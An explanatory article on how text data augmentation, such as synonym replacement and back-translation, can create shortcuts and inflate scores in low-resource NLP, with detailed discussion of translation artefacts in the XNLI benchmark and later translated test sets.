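# Shortcut learning caused by text data augmentation in low-resource language processing

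## How text augmentation works and how it can create a shortcut

Text augmentation enlarges a small training set for a language-processing model by adding altered or generated copies of existing examples. A team with 500 labelled film reviews might produce four variants of each, give every variant the label of its original, and train on all 2,500 texts. Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP*, describe the aim as making training data more diverse without collecting new data. The extra variety should keep the model from memorising the originals and help it handle new texts.

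Rewriting also leaves marks on a text, called artefacts, such as an odd synonym or the stiff wording of machine translation. If these artefacts correlate with the labels, or make the training texts look like the test texts, a model can score well without having learned the task. This is a form of shortcut learning, which many studies have documented in language models. It is much less clear how often augmentation causes it. Few experiments have tested the link directly, and much of the evidence for it comes from research on related questions.

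### What happens to a sentence

The table shows what each of the common methods does to an invented film review labelled "positive". The first four methods make up Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which dates from 2019.

| Method | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | | The story moves slowly, but Okafor gives a wonderful performance. |
| Synonym replacement | Exchange a few random words for synonyms | The narrative moves slowly, but Okafor gives a marvellous performance. |
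| Random insertion | Put a synonym of some word at a random position | The story moves slowly, but tale Okafor gives a wonderful performance. |
| Random swap | Let two words trade places | The story wonderful slowly, but Okafor gives a moves performance. |
| Random deletion | Drop each word with a small probability | The story slowly, but Okafor a wonderful performance. |
| Back-translation | Translate into French and back | The story is slow, but Okafor delivers a magnificent performance. |
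| Language-model rewriting | Ask a language model for a paraphrase | Although the pacing is unhurried, Okafor's performance is a genuine triumph. |

Every result keeps the label "positive". All these methods are "discrete", meaning that they change the words rather than the model's internal vectors. EDA normally takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words grouped by meaning, and looks them up without regard to context. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*, consider this a major drawback, especially for words with several meanings. Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, give a typical example, in which "the back roads of life" becomes "the backward road of life".

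Back-translation uses one system to translate a text into a second language and another to translate it back. The second system receives only the translation, so its output tends to keep the meaning of the original but differ in vocabulary and sentence structure. Mistakes from either direction stay in the result. Machine translation researchers also use the term for a related procedure, translating real target-language sentences into the source language to create synthetic training pairs. A language model needs only a prompt to rewrite a text, and it can also write new examples from just a label.

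*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), a comparison of augmentation methods, reports that EDA could roughly halve the training data needed on five benchmarks. EDA has done less well with later models. Pluščec and Šnajder report weak results on transformers, the architecture behind BERT and today's language models. This may be because a model pre-trained on a lot of text already treats synonyms similarly. Chen and colleagues tested a range of methods on 11 datasets and found that no single method was best in every case and that some augmentation lowered the score. These results are for models from 2021 and earlier.

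### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not part of the task, and that a model comes to rely on. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) built an example from film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another actor's name into a few negative ones. The inserted names appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 75. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify reviews as positive or negative.

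The model classified 77% of unaltered test reviews correctly. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they contained the "bad" actor's name, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they contained the "good" actor's name. When 1% of the training set contained planted names, the model misclassified every review with the wrong name. Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect to a few components of the network that responded to the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the rest of the review.

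The actors in a film do not determine whether a reviewer liked it. The link between name and label is therefore a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link that does not hold outside the dataset. It becomes a shortcut only when a model uses it. The 77% figure does not reveal the problem because ordinary reviews rarely mention either actor.

### Scarce labels and scarce languages

Augmentation is mostly used when data is scarce. The usual term for this, "low-resource", has two senses that are easy to confuse. A low-resource setting is a task with few labelled examples, in any language, so a task with fifty labelled English news stories would qualify. *Adversarial Word Dilution as Text Data Augmentation in Low-Resource Regime* (2023) formally defines this as having *k* labelled texts for each class, with *k* small. A low-resource language has little text, few labelled datasets and weak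 tools, such as translators and synonym dictionaries.

The difference matters because augmentation depends on those tools. Someone with only fifty labeled English examples still has WordNet and excellent translation systems. For a language such as Fongbe, spoken in Benin, both labeled data and tools are inadequate. Feng and colleagues note that resources like WordNet may be hard to use for such languages, and Pluščec and Šnajder make a similar point about back-translation, which combines the errors of two poor translation systems. Success with fifty English examples is therefore weak evidence that augmentation will work for Fongbe.

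### Inference and translated text

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", then "A man is playing an instrument" follows from it, "The stage is empty" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" does neither.

Lexical overlap, the share of words that the premise and hypothesis have in common, can act as a shortcut here. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the overlap is high will do well on many datasets, but it will wrongly conclude that "The dog chased the cat" entails "The cat chased the dog". The hypotheses alone can also provide a shortcut. Researchers check for this with a hypothesis-only baseline, a model that never sees the premise. With three equally common labels, such a model should get a third of the answers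 right. A clearly higher score shows that the wording of the hypotheses helps predict the labels.

Translated text is often simpler and more literal than text originally written in the same language, and linguists call these traits translationese. The term dates back to Gellerstam's work in 1986, and *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts* (2022) applies it to both human and machine translation. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier for English identified machine-translated text as translated with 90% accuracy, though its training data contained no machine translation. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (2023) describes how such classifiers may themselves take a shortcut by relying on differences in topic between translated and original texts instead of differences in language.

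There are four routes from augmentation to a score that the model has not earned.

### Accidents that augmentation repeats

Small datasets often contain chance links between words and categories. *Selective Text Augmentation with Word Roles for Low-Resource Text Classification* (Guo, Han and Huang, 2022) gives examples from 100 documents drawn from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts in 20 categories. The team looked for words that were statistically associated with a category but had little to do with it in meaning. For "electronics", these included "Caruth", "Oliver" and "signature". With about five documents per category, one frequent poster would be enough to produce such a link. In the team's preliminary experiments, classifiers usually took these words as evidence for the category.

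Suppose the name "Okafor" occurs in two training texts, both labelled positive. Adding four variants of each gives ten texts that contain the name, all positive. The proportion has not changed, but the training data now pairs the name with the positive label five times as often. Synonym replacement varies the words around the name but leaves the name itself alone, because the synonym dictionary has no entry for it. If each original contains "wonderful" once and replacement changes it in half of the variants, each set of one original and four variants contains "wonderful" three times on average and "Okafor" five times, so the name becomes the most consistent sign of the label even though its link to the label is accidental.

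*Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection with Deep Learning and Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that not every word has a synonym. When EDA finds none, it can return an exact duplicate, according to *Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (2023). *SMOTE* (2011), which proposes interpolating between examples of a rare class, explains that duplicating those examples instead makes a classifier draw ever tighter boundaries around them.

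Pluščec and Šnajder relay a suggestion by Rizos and colleagues that replacing words with similar ones instead makes a model depend less on single words and more on patterns across the sentence. This is plausible for a word that gets replaced, such as "wonderful", but it doesn't stop the model from relying on "Okafor", which the augmentation leaves in place.

Guo and colleagues, who warn that misleading words "may be enhanced after augmentation", come closest to testing this. They designed selective edits, including an insertion step that avoids words whose link with the class is only statistical. Using DistilBERT, a compact model from 2019, they compared this step with random insertion on three datasets. With 50 training texts, selective insertion scored 1.4 points higher on average (42.0% against 40.6%). With 100, it scored 0.7 points lower.

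Their full method did clearly better than a version of EDA, including on news from sources outside the training data, where it averaged 62.1% against 58.0%. But its strongest operation joins words that are truly related to a class, which would help whether or not random edits had strengthened accidental associations. The EDA version also did a little better on the outside sources than no augmentation (56.5%), so it is unlikely that its edits did much harm.

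No published experiment seems to isolate this route. Such an experiment would have to plant a name in a few texts, train models with and without synonym replacement, and count how often the name changes the prediction. Eshuijs and colleagues planted names but did not augment their data.

### Augmenting one class more than another

Many datasets have far more examples of one class than of another, and researchers often augment only the rare class to correct this. *Transfer Learning and Augmentation for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2021), which had nearly eight negative examples for every positive one, back-translated the positives. The 2021 hate-speech project augmented tweets in its "hate" and "offensive" classes. The practice continues in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), which compares copying, paraphrasing, generation and back-translation as ways to add examples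 to rare emotion classes.

The problem with using augmentation to balance classes is that most or all of the machine-generated text ends up in the rare class. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts, of which 100 are positive, and someone adds 800 back-translated positives to even out the classes. The translation system overuses one phrase, which appears in 30% of back-translated texts and 2% of natural ones, regardless of their label.

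| Training set | Positive texts with the phrase | Negative texts with the phrase | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 texts | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Plus 800 back-translated positives | 242 | 18 | 93% |
| Plus eight back-translations of every text | 242 | 2,178 | 10% |

Before augmentation, 10% of the texts containing the phrase were positive, the same share as in the whole dataset, so the phrase carried no information about the class. After augmentation, half of all texts are positive, so an uninformative phrase would have a positive share of 50%. The phrase's actual share is 93%, and the translator caused the increase beyond 50%. Augmenting both classes at the same rate removes the link between the phrase and the positive class, but leaves the classes as imbalanced as before. That imbalance has to be addressed separately, for instance by giving errors on the rare class more weight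 in training.

A model that relied on the phrase would classify every natural text containing it as positive, and would be wrong for nine in ten of them. Only 2% of natural texts contain the phrase, so these errors would lower accuracy on a natural test set by at most 1.8 points and would be easy to miss.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) writes the general mechanism as Y → Z → X, where the label Y determines a hidden attribute Z, which produces a visible feature X in the text. In the invented dataset, Z is whether the text went through the translator, and X is the phrase.

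Models pick up a style cue when it is strong enough. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama 2 to rewrite texts in a formal or casual style, depending on the label. In their emotion data, every "excitement" text became formal, every "neutral" text became casual, and the emotions in between had a mix of both styles. BERT, a model from 2018, scored 89% on a test set with the same pattern and 30% on one with the pattern reversed. However, the two styles were deliberately made different, and they differ much more than a text and its back-translation do.

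*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment closer to ordinary practice. The training data contained real news by human writers and fake news by both human writers and ChatGPT, so machine-written text appeared only in the fake class. On a dataset of celebrity news, the 2019 model RoBERTa-Large detected 99.9% of the machine-written fakes, but it classified only 24% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of real articles as real.

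Su and colleagues then added paraphrased real articles to the training data. The 24% rose to 91%, and accuracy on human-written fakes also rose, from 78% to 84%. They attributed the original bias to shortcuts, and *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) still cites it in those terms. The improvement suggests that one-sided augmentation contributed to the bias, because the repair put machine-written text in both classes. But it is not a clean test. ChatGPT had invented the fake articles from a title and a short description, so they differed from real news in content as well as style, and the repaired detector also had more training data.

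An artefact that software can detect need not become a shortcut. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, examined a set of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always text from a real document and a language model had written all the wrong ones. A classifier that saw only surface statistics, such as word rarity, could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.562 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

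Xin then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, one on the original questions and one on a version with every option reworded. Xin tested both models on reworded questions with one wrong option restored to its original wording. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the model trained on the originals and by 2.7 for the other, which is no sign of extra reliance on the artefact. This null result is weak evidence, though, because each model was trained only once, for 60 steps, and both stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing (28% and 30% on the original questions). The restored wrong option was also machine-written, so it might not attract a model that had learned to prefer human prose.

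*The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (2025) adds generated texts only to under-represented categories. With 50 original speeches and 150 synthetic ones, its classifier scored 3.1% higher than the benchmark model that the synthetic data was supposed to match. The paper treats the excess as moderate overfitting, but an artefact in the synthetic texts could also produce it, as could other factors.

No experiment appears to isolate one-sided augmentation either. Such an experiment would need two training sets of the same size, one with all the back-translations in a single class and one with the same number spread over both classes. It would then compare how models trained on each set classify natural texts containing phrases that the translation system often produces.

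### Added text that resembles the test set

Augmentation can also raise a model's score by making the training set resemble the test set in ways unrelated to the task. Multilingual test sets are often translated from English. A Spanish test set made this way contains translationese, which a model trained on translated or back-translated text has already encountered. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (2023) notes that the known artefacts of such benchmarks favour models trained on machine-translated data. The main evidence comes from experiments with XNLI, a translated NLI benchmark.

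The artefact can raise the score here without predicting any label, because it makes the training texts more similar to the test texts. Strictly speaking, this is not a shortcut. The score is still misleading if the model is meant for sentences that Spanish speakers write themselves, but the similarity is a legitimate advantage if the system will process translated text.

### Variants on both sides of the split

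In the last route, a team augments the data before splitting it, so variants of the same source example end up in both the training set and the test set.

Suppose each source example and its four variants form a group of five, and a random split puts 80% of all texts in the training set. The chance that a test text has none of the other four in training is about 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%, so almost every test text has a near-copy in the training set. A model that has memorized four sentences about Okafor as positive will label the fifth correctly, whether or not it has learned to classify sentiment.

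A grouped split prevents this by keeping a source example and all its variants on the same side. Splitting the original data first and augmenting only the training part is even simpler. This kind of leakage also hides the effects of one-sided augmentation. In the invented dataset, a test set drawn after augmentation would contain back-translated positives, so the translator's phrase would still predict the label there.

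### Wrong labels are a separate fault

Augmentation can lower accuracy without creating a shortcut, by making labels wrong. For example, deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" makes the label "negative" wrong. Pluščec and Šnajder call the probability that a method preserves the correct label its "safety". Safer methods do not always work better. In results they cite, random swap and random deletion improved models more than synonym replacement and insertion, which tend to preserve labels.

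A shortcut can form even when every label is correct. All 800 back-translated positives in the invented dataset may really be positive, so people who reread augmented texts to catch wrong labels could read all of them and find nothing wrong. Wrong labels teach the model something false about the task and usually lower the ordinary test score. With a shortcut, that score may hold steady or even rise, while the errors are concentrated in texts where the artefact and the label no longer occur together.

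A drop in accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. When Chen and colleagues used a language model to replace words, accuracy on 20 Newsgroups fell from 65.2% to 60.0%. The new words may have changed the meaning of some posts or left artefacts in them. The drop may also be due to chance, since the reported uncertainty around the lower figure is 14.4 points.

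## Back-translated training data and translated test sets in XNLI

In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) provide the best evidence that altered training text can raise a score by resembling the test set. They replaced an English NLI training set with a back-translated copy. Accuracy rose on translated test sets, but not clearly on a test set that Spanish speakers had written themselves. The models date from 2019 and 2020, so the exact figures are outdated, but later work has found similar patterns in Basque and Greek.

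### The construction of XNLI

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built XNLI to measure how well a model trained on English inference data performs in other languages. They took 2,500 English premises from ten sources, ranging from telephone conversations to the novel *Captain Blood*, and had crowd workers write three hypotheses for each, one per label. Professional translators translated the 7,500 pairs into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. Every translated pair kept the label of its English original. XNLI has no human-written training set, so teams usually start from MultiNLI, an English collection of about 393,000 pairs.

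Conneau and colleagues had the translators work on premises and hypotheses separately, to keep context from a premise out of its hypothesis. Separate translation tends to reduce the lexical overlap between the two. In the invented pair "The old man picked up his coat and left" and "The old man left", every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. One translator might render the premise as "El anciano cogió su abrigo y se marchó", and another the hypothesis as "El viejo se fue". Both translations are correct and the first sentence still entails the second, but the two sentences share only "el" and "se".

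The overlap shortcut arises because people who write an entailed hypothesis often shorten the premise. A model that relies on this shortcut is less likely to label the Spanish pair an entailment. Other cues remain after translation. In all 15 languages, a word for "no", "not" or "never" was one of the two best signs of a contradiction.

Conneau and colleagues checked whether translation had changed the labels by having bilingual annotators relabel samples of 100 pairs. The annotators recovered the agreed label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. The check cannot detect a drop in overlap, because such a drop leaves the label correct.

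### Five training sets of equal size

There are two common ways to apply English training data to XNLI. In "translate-test", a machine translation system translates the test set into English, and an English model classifies it. In "zero-shot" transfer, a multilingual model trains on English examples and then classifies the test set in the target language. Either way, the model trains on text that people wrote in English and is tested on translations.

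Artetxe and colleagues examined the effect of this mismatch using RoBERTa, an English model, and XLM-R, a multilingual model pre-trained on 100 languages. They trained both models on the original MultiNLI and on English back-translations of it through Spanish and through Finnish. They also trained XLM-R on machine translations of MultiNLI into Spanish and into Finnish. Their systems translated premises and hypotheses separately, as XNLI's translators had done.

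Each version replaced the original data, so this was not augmentation in the usual sense. Each version also had the same number of examples as the original, and a repeated sentence received the same translation each time, so the number of different sentences did not grow. More data therefore cannot explain any improvement, and the experiment isolates the effect of the kind of text.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the XNLI development set, averaged over 15 languages and five training runs.

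| Training text | RoBERTa, test sets translated into English | XLM-R, test sets translated into English | XLM-R, test sets in the target languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 77.7 | 77.9 | 81.0 |
| Back-translated through Spanish | 81.7 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| Back-translated through Finnish | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Machine-translated into Spanish | – | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Machine-translated into Finnish | – | 80.5 | 83.4 |

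Back-translating the training data through Finnish raised RoBERTa's average by 4.6 points and XLM-R's score on target-language test sets by 2.2 points. On English, the only language in XNLI without translated text, RoBERTa rose only from 91.2% to 91.4%, and XLM-R fell from 90.4% to 89.5%. RoBERTa gained most on some of the languages with the lowest scores, such as Hindi (from 70.5% to 77.6%) and Urdu (from 66.8% to 73.6%), compared with a gain of 2.8 points on Spanish.

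When the test sets were machine-translated into English, XLM-R did better after training on Finnish (80.5%) than after training on English (77.9%), which is especially odd if the language of the training data is what matters. Moving from original to translated text reduced accuracy more than moving from one language to another.

### A test set written in Spanish

These results could mean that training on paraphrases makes a model better at inference in general, or that it helps only with translated text. To find out which, Artetxe and colleagues needed a test set originally written in another language, and they knew of none.

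They therefore made one in Spanish. They collected premises from five websites, including a newspaper, an economics forum and a celebrity magazine, and asked native speakers to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each. The result had 2,490 pairs, as many as XNLI's development set. Professional translators and a machine each then produced an English version. XLM-R can read all three versions:

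| Training text | Original Spanish | Human translation into English | Machine translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 81.0 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Back-translated through Spanish | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Back-translated through Finnish | 80.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Machine-translated into Spanish | 81.3 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Machine-translated into Finnish | 81.1 | 78.3 | 78.9 |

The four altered training sets changed accuracy on the original Spanish by between −0.2 and +0.4 points, and scores typically varied by about 0.3 points from run to run. All four raised accuracy on the human translation by 0.8 to 1.3 points. RoBERTa, which could be tested only on the two English versions, gained up to 1.8 points on the human translation and 1.5 on the machine translation.

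In XNLI the English text is original and the Spanish is translated, and the reverse is true in the new set. Back-translated training data improved results on Spanish in XNLI and on English in the new set, so the gains appeared on the translated text in both cases, whatever its language. This is strong evidence against a general improvement in inference, although it comes from one new test set and the margins are small. For XLM-R on the machine-translated version, two of the gains were only 0.4 points, no larger than the biggest change on the original Spanish.

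Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) later found a similar reversal in Basque, a low-resource language, in *XNLIeu*. They machine-translated XNLI into Basque, had professionals correct a copy of the translation, and built a native set of 621 pairs from recent Basque news. They trained a smaller XLM-R model on the original English MultiNLI and on machine translations of it into 14 other languages.

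On the uncorrected machine-translated Basque test set, 12 of the 14 translated training sets scored higher than the original English, with Arabic the highest at 71.2% against 69.0% for English. On the native Basque test set, none of them beat English, which scored 65.3%, compared with 65.0% for Spanish and 61.9% for Arabic. Heredia and colleagues attribute the differences on native text to how close each language is to Basque and how many loanwords they share. An advantage for original over translated training text would also explain why English came first. The native set also differs in that its writers were told to avoid well-known giveaways, such as using negation to make contradictions.

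The Basque results also show a limit to this explanation. A larger XLM-R scored 76.4% on the native set after training on MultiNLI translated into Basque, against 73.8% after training on English. Multilingual BERT, which was weaker in Basque, scored 62.8% and 52.4%. Training on Basque still helped on native text, though by about two points less than on translated text. When a model is very weak in a language, translated training data can improve its command of that language as well as adapt it to translations.

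### Overlap, opposites and numbers

To find out what back-translation had changed in the models, Artetxe and colleagues used English tests that each target one weakness, from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on the original data and after training on data back-translated through Finnish.

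| Test | What the test does | Original | Back-translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 64.9 | 80.6 |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 59.1 | 67.8 |
| Antonymy | Pairs a sentence with a copy in which one word becomes its opposite | 72.9 | 56.6 |
| Numerical reasoning | Changes a number or puts "more than" or "less than" before it | 65.7 | 57.2 |
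| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word in the hypothesis | 86.5 | 86.6 |

Adding "and true is true" lowers the overlap, because the premise usually contains few of these words, but it does not change the correct label. After training on the original data, RoBERTa scored 64.9% on such pairs, compared with its usual 91% or so on English. After training on back-translated data, it scored 80.6%. Translating premises and hypotheses separately probably produced many training examples in which an entailed hypothesis shared few words with its premise, so low overlap became weaker evidence against entailment. The test pairs are original English apart from the added words, so the improvement is not confined to translated text.

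The losses are just as large. Accuracy fell by 16.3 points on antonyms and 8.5 on numbers. XLM-R lost 17.8 and 5.1 points on the same tests. Artetxe and colleagues do not explain these losses in detail, but a likely reason is that back-translation obscures small contrasts. "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" contrast in meaning because of a single word. When a machine rewords both sentences in a pair, changes of word often don't affect the meaning, so a model trained on such pairs may learn to give these changes less weight.

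The antonym test is less exact than it looks. Every pair in it has the label "contradiction", so a model that chose that label less often would score lower. Naik and colleagues had three people check 100 of the pairs, and at least two of the three agreed with the label for only 86. Even so, a drop of 16 points is hard to dismiss, and it did not show in RoBERTa's average XNLI score, which rose.

### A bias against "entailment"

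The labels that the models chose also point to lexical overlap. Each of XNLI's three labels is correct for a third of the pairs. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* reports that RoBERTa, trained on original text, stayed close to these shares in English but not on the translated test sets:

| Share of answers on the translated test sets | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
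|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original training text | 23.2% | 40.7% | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa, back-translated through Finnish | 30.2% | 35.7% | 34.1% |
| Correct shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A model that treats low overlap as evidence against entailment would make this mistake. But Artetxe and colleagues report no count of shared words. They infer the lower overlap from how the translators worked and how the models behaved.

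They also tested how much of the gain came from this bias. A classifier scores each label and chooses the highest-scoring one. For each language, they added a constant to each label's score so that the model predicted each label a third of the time. RoBERTa's average rose from 77.7% to 80.6% with the original training data, but only from 82.3% to 82.8% with the back-translated data. The correction used the true label shares of the set it was tested on, which the authors call "a form of cheating", so it is useful only for diagnosis.

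The correction reduced the advantage of back-translation from 4.6 to 2.2 points for RoBERTa, and from 2.2 to 0.9 for XLM-R. The bias against "entailment" therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the gain. The rest could come from other features of translated text, or from overlap affecting individual pairs in ways that a constant cannot correct.

### Which model relied on the shortcut

The clearest shortcut in this experiment was the reliance on overlap by the model trained on the original text. Back-translation reduced that reliance and also made the training data more similar to the test data, so the experiment does not prove that back-translation creates a shortcut. Artetxe and colleagues note that one could say the original datasets contain the artefact and that translation alters or even reduces it.

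The flat score on the Spanish-written set does not establish how good the back-translated model is. People wrote each hypothesis in that set for a given premise, much as the English crowd workers had, so overlap probably still correlated with entailment. A model that stopped relying on overlap would therefore gain little on this test. A fairer comparison needs original text in which overlap does not predict the label. HANS, an English test set from 2019, was designed for this, but the experiment did not include it.

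The word-overlap test comes closest, and back-translation improved results on it a great deal. Results on the antonym and number tests got worse. Back-translation seems to have made the models less dependent on word overlap but worse at detecting small differences in meaning. The first change raised XNLI scores, which largely did not reflect the second.

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *XLDA*, trained multilingual BERT on pairs with the premise in one language and the hypothesis in another. Accuracy on XNLI rose in all 14 languages they tested, by as much as 4.8 points for Swahili, and they credited data augmentation. Artetxe and colleagues argue that the method may help because sentences in two languages share few words, which removes surface patterns such as word overlap.

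Two of the earlier findings fit this reading. Mixing languages within a pair worked much better than adding whole pairs in other languages, and translation quality made little difference. But Singh and colleagues also improved accuracy on the English part of XNLI from 81.5% to 83.4%, and on an English question-answering set by about a point. Neither English test set was translated, so translation artefacts in the test data cannot explain those gains. Artetxe and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with XLDA, and their reinterpretation probably accounts for only part of XLDA's success.

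### Weaker effects in question answering

Artetxe and colleagues repeated their comparison on question answering, where a model must find in a passage the answer to a question. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. On test sets translated into English from MLQA, a multilingual benchmark, RoBERTa improved from 61.8 to 62.4 after back-translation through Spanish, and XLM-R improved from 61.9 to 62.5.

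XLM-R showed no clear gain when tested on MLQA in the target languages (72.7 against 72.8). On XQuAD, another translated benchmark, its score rose from 79.0 to 79.5 with Spanish back-translation and fell to 78.7 with Finnish.

The way these benchmarks were translated may explain the difference from XNLI. XQuAD's translators saw the passage and the question together, and MLQA's saw the sentence containing the answer while translating the question, so they could use the same word in both places. Machine translation into English handled passages and questions separately, which would explain why a small gain appeared only there. However, nobody tested this explanation by comparing joint and separate translations of the same questions, and question answering also differs from inference in other ways.

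### Wrong labels in Hindi and Urdu

XNLI's second problem is translation errors, which affect low-resource languages most. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, asked native speakers to relabel 200 pairs each in English, Hindi and Urdu. The new labels matched XNLI's for 90.5% of the English pairs, 66.5% of the Hindi pairs and 60% of the Urdu pairs. Labels matched more often when Google's translations of the English pairs replaced the professional ones, at 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu. In one Urdu example, "a pretty scary day" was translated as a beautiful day.

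Agrawal and colleagues also repeated the back-translation experiment with XLM-R and a different translation system. Average accuracy on the 14 human-translated test sets rose from 79.9% to 81.7%, while English accuracy barely changed (89.3% and 89.2%). This supports the original finding.

Agrawal and colleagues then compared XNLI's professional translations with pairs that Google had translated from English into each language and back. After training on original English, XLM-R scored 10.9 points higher on the Google version for Swahili and 10.8 for Urdu, but only 2.0 for Spanish. After training on back-translated data, the gaps for Swahili and Urdu were still 10.5 and 9.2 points. They take such gaps as a sign of errors in the professional translations. Machine translation is also more literal, which may keep overlap higher and make the pairs easier, so the gap probably reflects more than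 wrong labels.

A low XNLI score for Hindi or Urdu can mean that the model is weak, that it relies on overlap, or that the test labels are wrong. Back-translated training data can reduce the model's reliance on overlap, but it cannot correct the test labels.

### Translated benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

In the closest recent parallel, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained open models to reason in Greek, using mostly synthetic examples. They tested the models on 250 mathematics questions that people translated from English and 1,095 others that a language model translated. The translating model came from the same commercial family as the models that wrote most of the Greek training examples.

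| Model | Human-translated questions | Machine-translated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before Greek training | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Trained on Greek reasoning | 93.6% | 95.3% |

The original model led the Greek-trained model by two points, or only five answers, on the human-translated questions, but trailed it by 4.6 points on the machine-translated ones. Two other Greek-trained versions also did better on the machine-translated questions than on the human-translated ones, while the original model did worse. The two sets contain different questions, but a difference in difficulty should have shifted all the models' scores in the same direction.

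Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the Greek-trained models had adapted to the translator's style. Searching the training data for test questions would not reveal this, because the training data shared the test's style but not its questions. The result suggests that the problem in XNLI can return when one family of language models supplies both the training data and the test. The evidence is not conclusive, because changing only the random seed moved accuracy by up to 7.7 points on another Greek test.

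The effect looks small elsewhere. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) looked for inflated scores on English benchmarks translated into Chinese. In one comparison, accuracy across three models was 2.2 points higher on original English questions than on the same questions translated into Chinese and back (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). The difference fell to 1.5 points, with an interval that included zero, when they excluded a model whose answers were often hard to parse automatically. When they had a language model rewrite the Chinese questions in more natural wording, scores changed mainly on questions that showed strong traces of translation. Chinese has abundant text and good translators, so these results are weak evidence about Basque or Urdu.

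Recent work on languages with fewer resources focuses more on outright translation errors. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) points out that machine translation is more likely to introduce mistakes when a language has fewer resources. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found invented words in Icelandic translations of a science test. The annotators accepted no items as valid in a sample from another machine-translated Icelandic benchmark.

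*MultiLoKo* (2025) compared human and machine translations of questions about local knowledge. Machine translation lowered every model's average score, but for nearly all the models it raised the score in at least some languages, in some cases by more than ten points. A language's resource level does not reliably predict where scores will drop. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower in French, a high-resource language, than in English. The paper attributes part of such gaps to translation errors and details of the evaluation.

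A translated test may also cover the wrong content. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on native benchmarks in five Nordic and Baltic languages and on machine translations of MMLU, an English exam-style test. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.89 for one of the native exams, whose subjects overlap with MMLU's, but 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a native Chinese benchmark correlated with human judgements of the models at 0.68, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated versions of MMLU. Differences in content alone could explain both results, without any effect of translationese.

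### Building better test sets

Artetxe and colleagues recommend giving English and the other languages test sets of the same kind. The most direct way is to have people write examples in every language. A cheaper option is to write them in one language other than English and translate them into the rest, including English. If a team starts from English, its translators should work on whole documents to keep the wording of a premise and its hypothesis consistent.

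Translation from English remains common for low-resource languages. For *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), people translated the English test set into Burmese, and the training data was machine-translated. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) demonstrates an alternative in Hebrew. A language model fluent in Hebrew turns datasets that Hebrew speakers had annotated for other tasks into premises and hypotheses. The paper recommends using such tests alongside translated ones. The method requires a capable language model and existing annotated data, and many low-resource languages have neither.

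As a smaller safeguard, Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that teams that cannot avoid machine translation have people translate a few hundred of the questions and compare the scores. When they compared scores on 250 questions that another laboratory had already translated, a different model came out ahead. However, human translations can also favour models trained on back-translated text, as they did in XNLI. Only text that speakers wrote in their own language can rule out that advantage.

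## Back-translation and the direction of machine translation test sets

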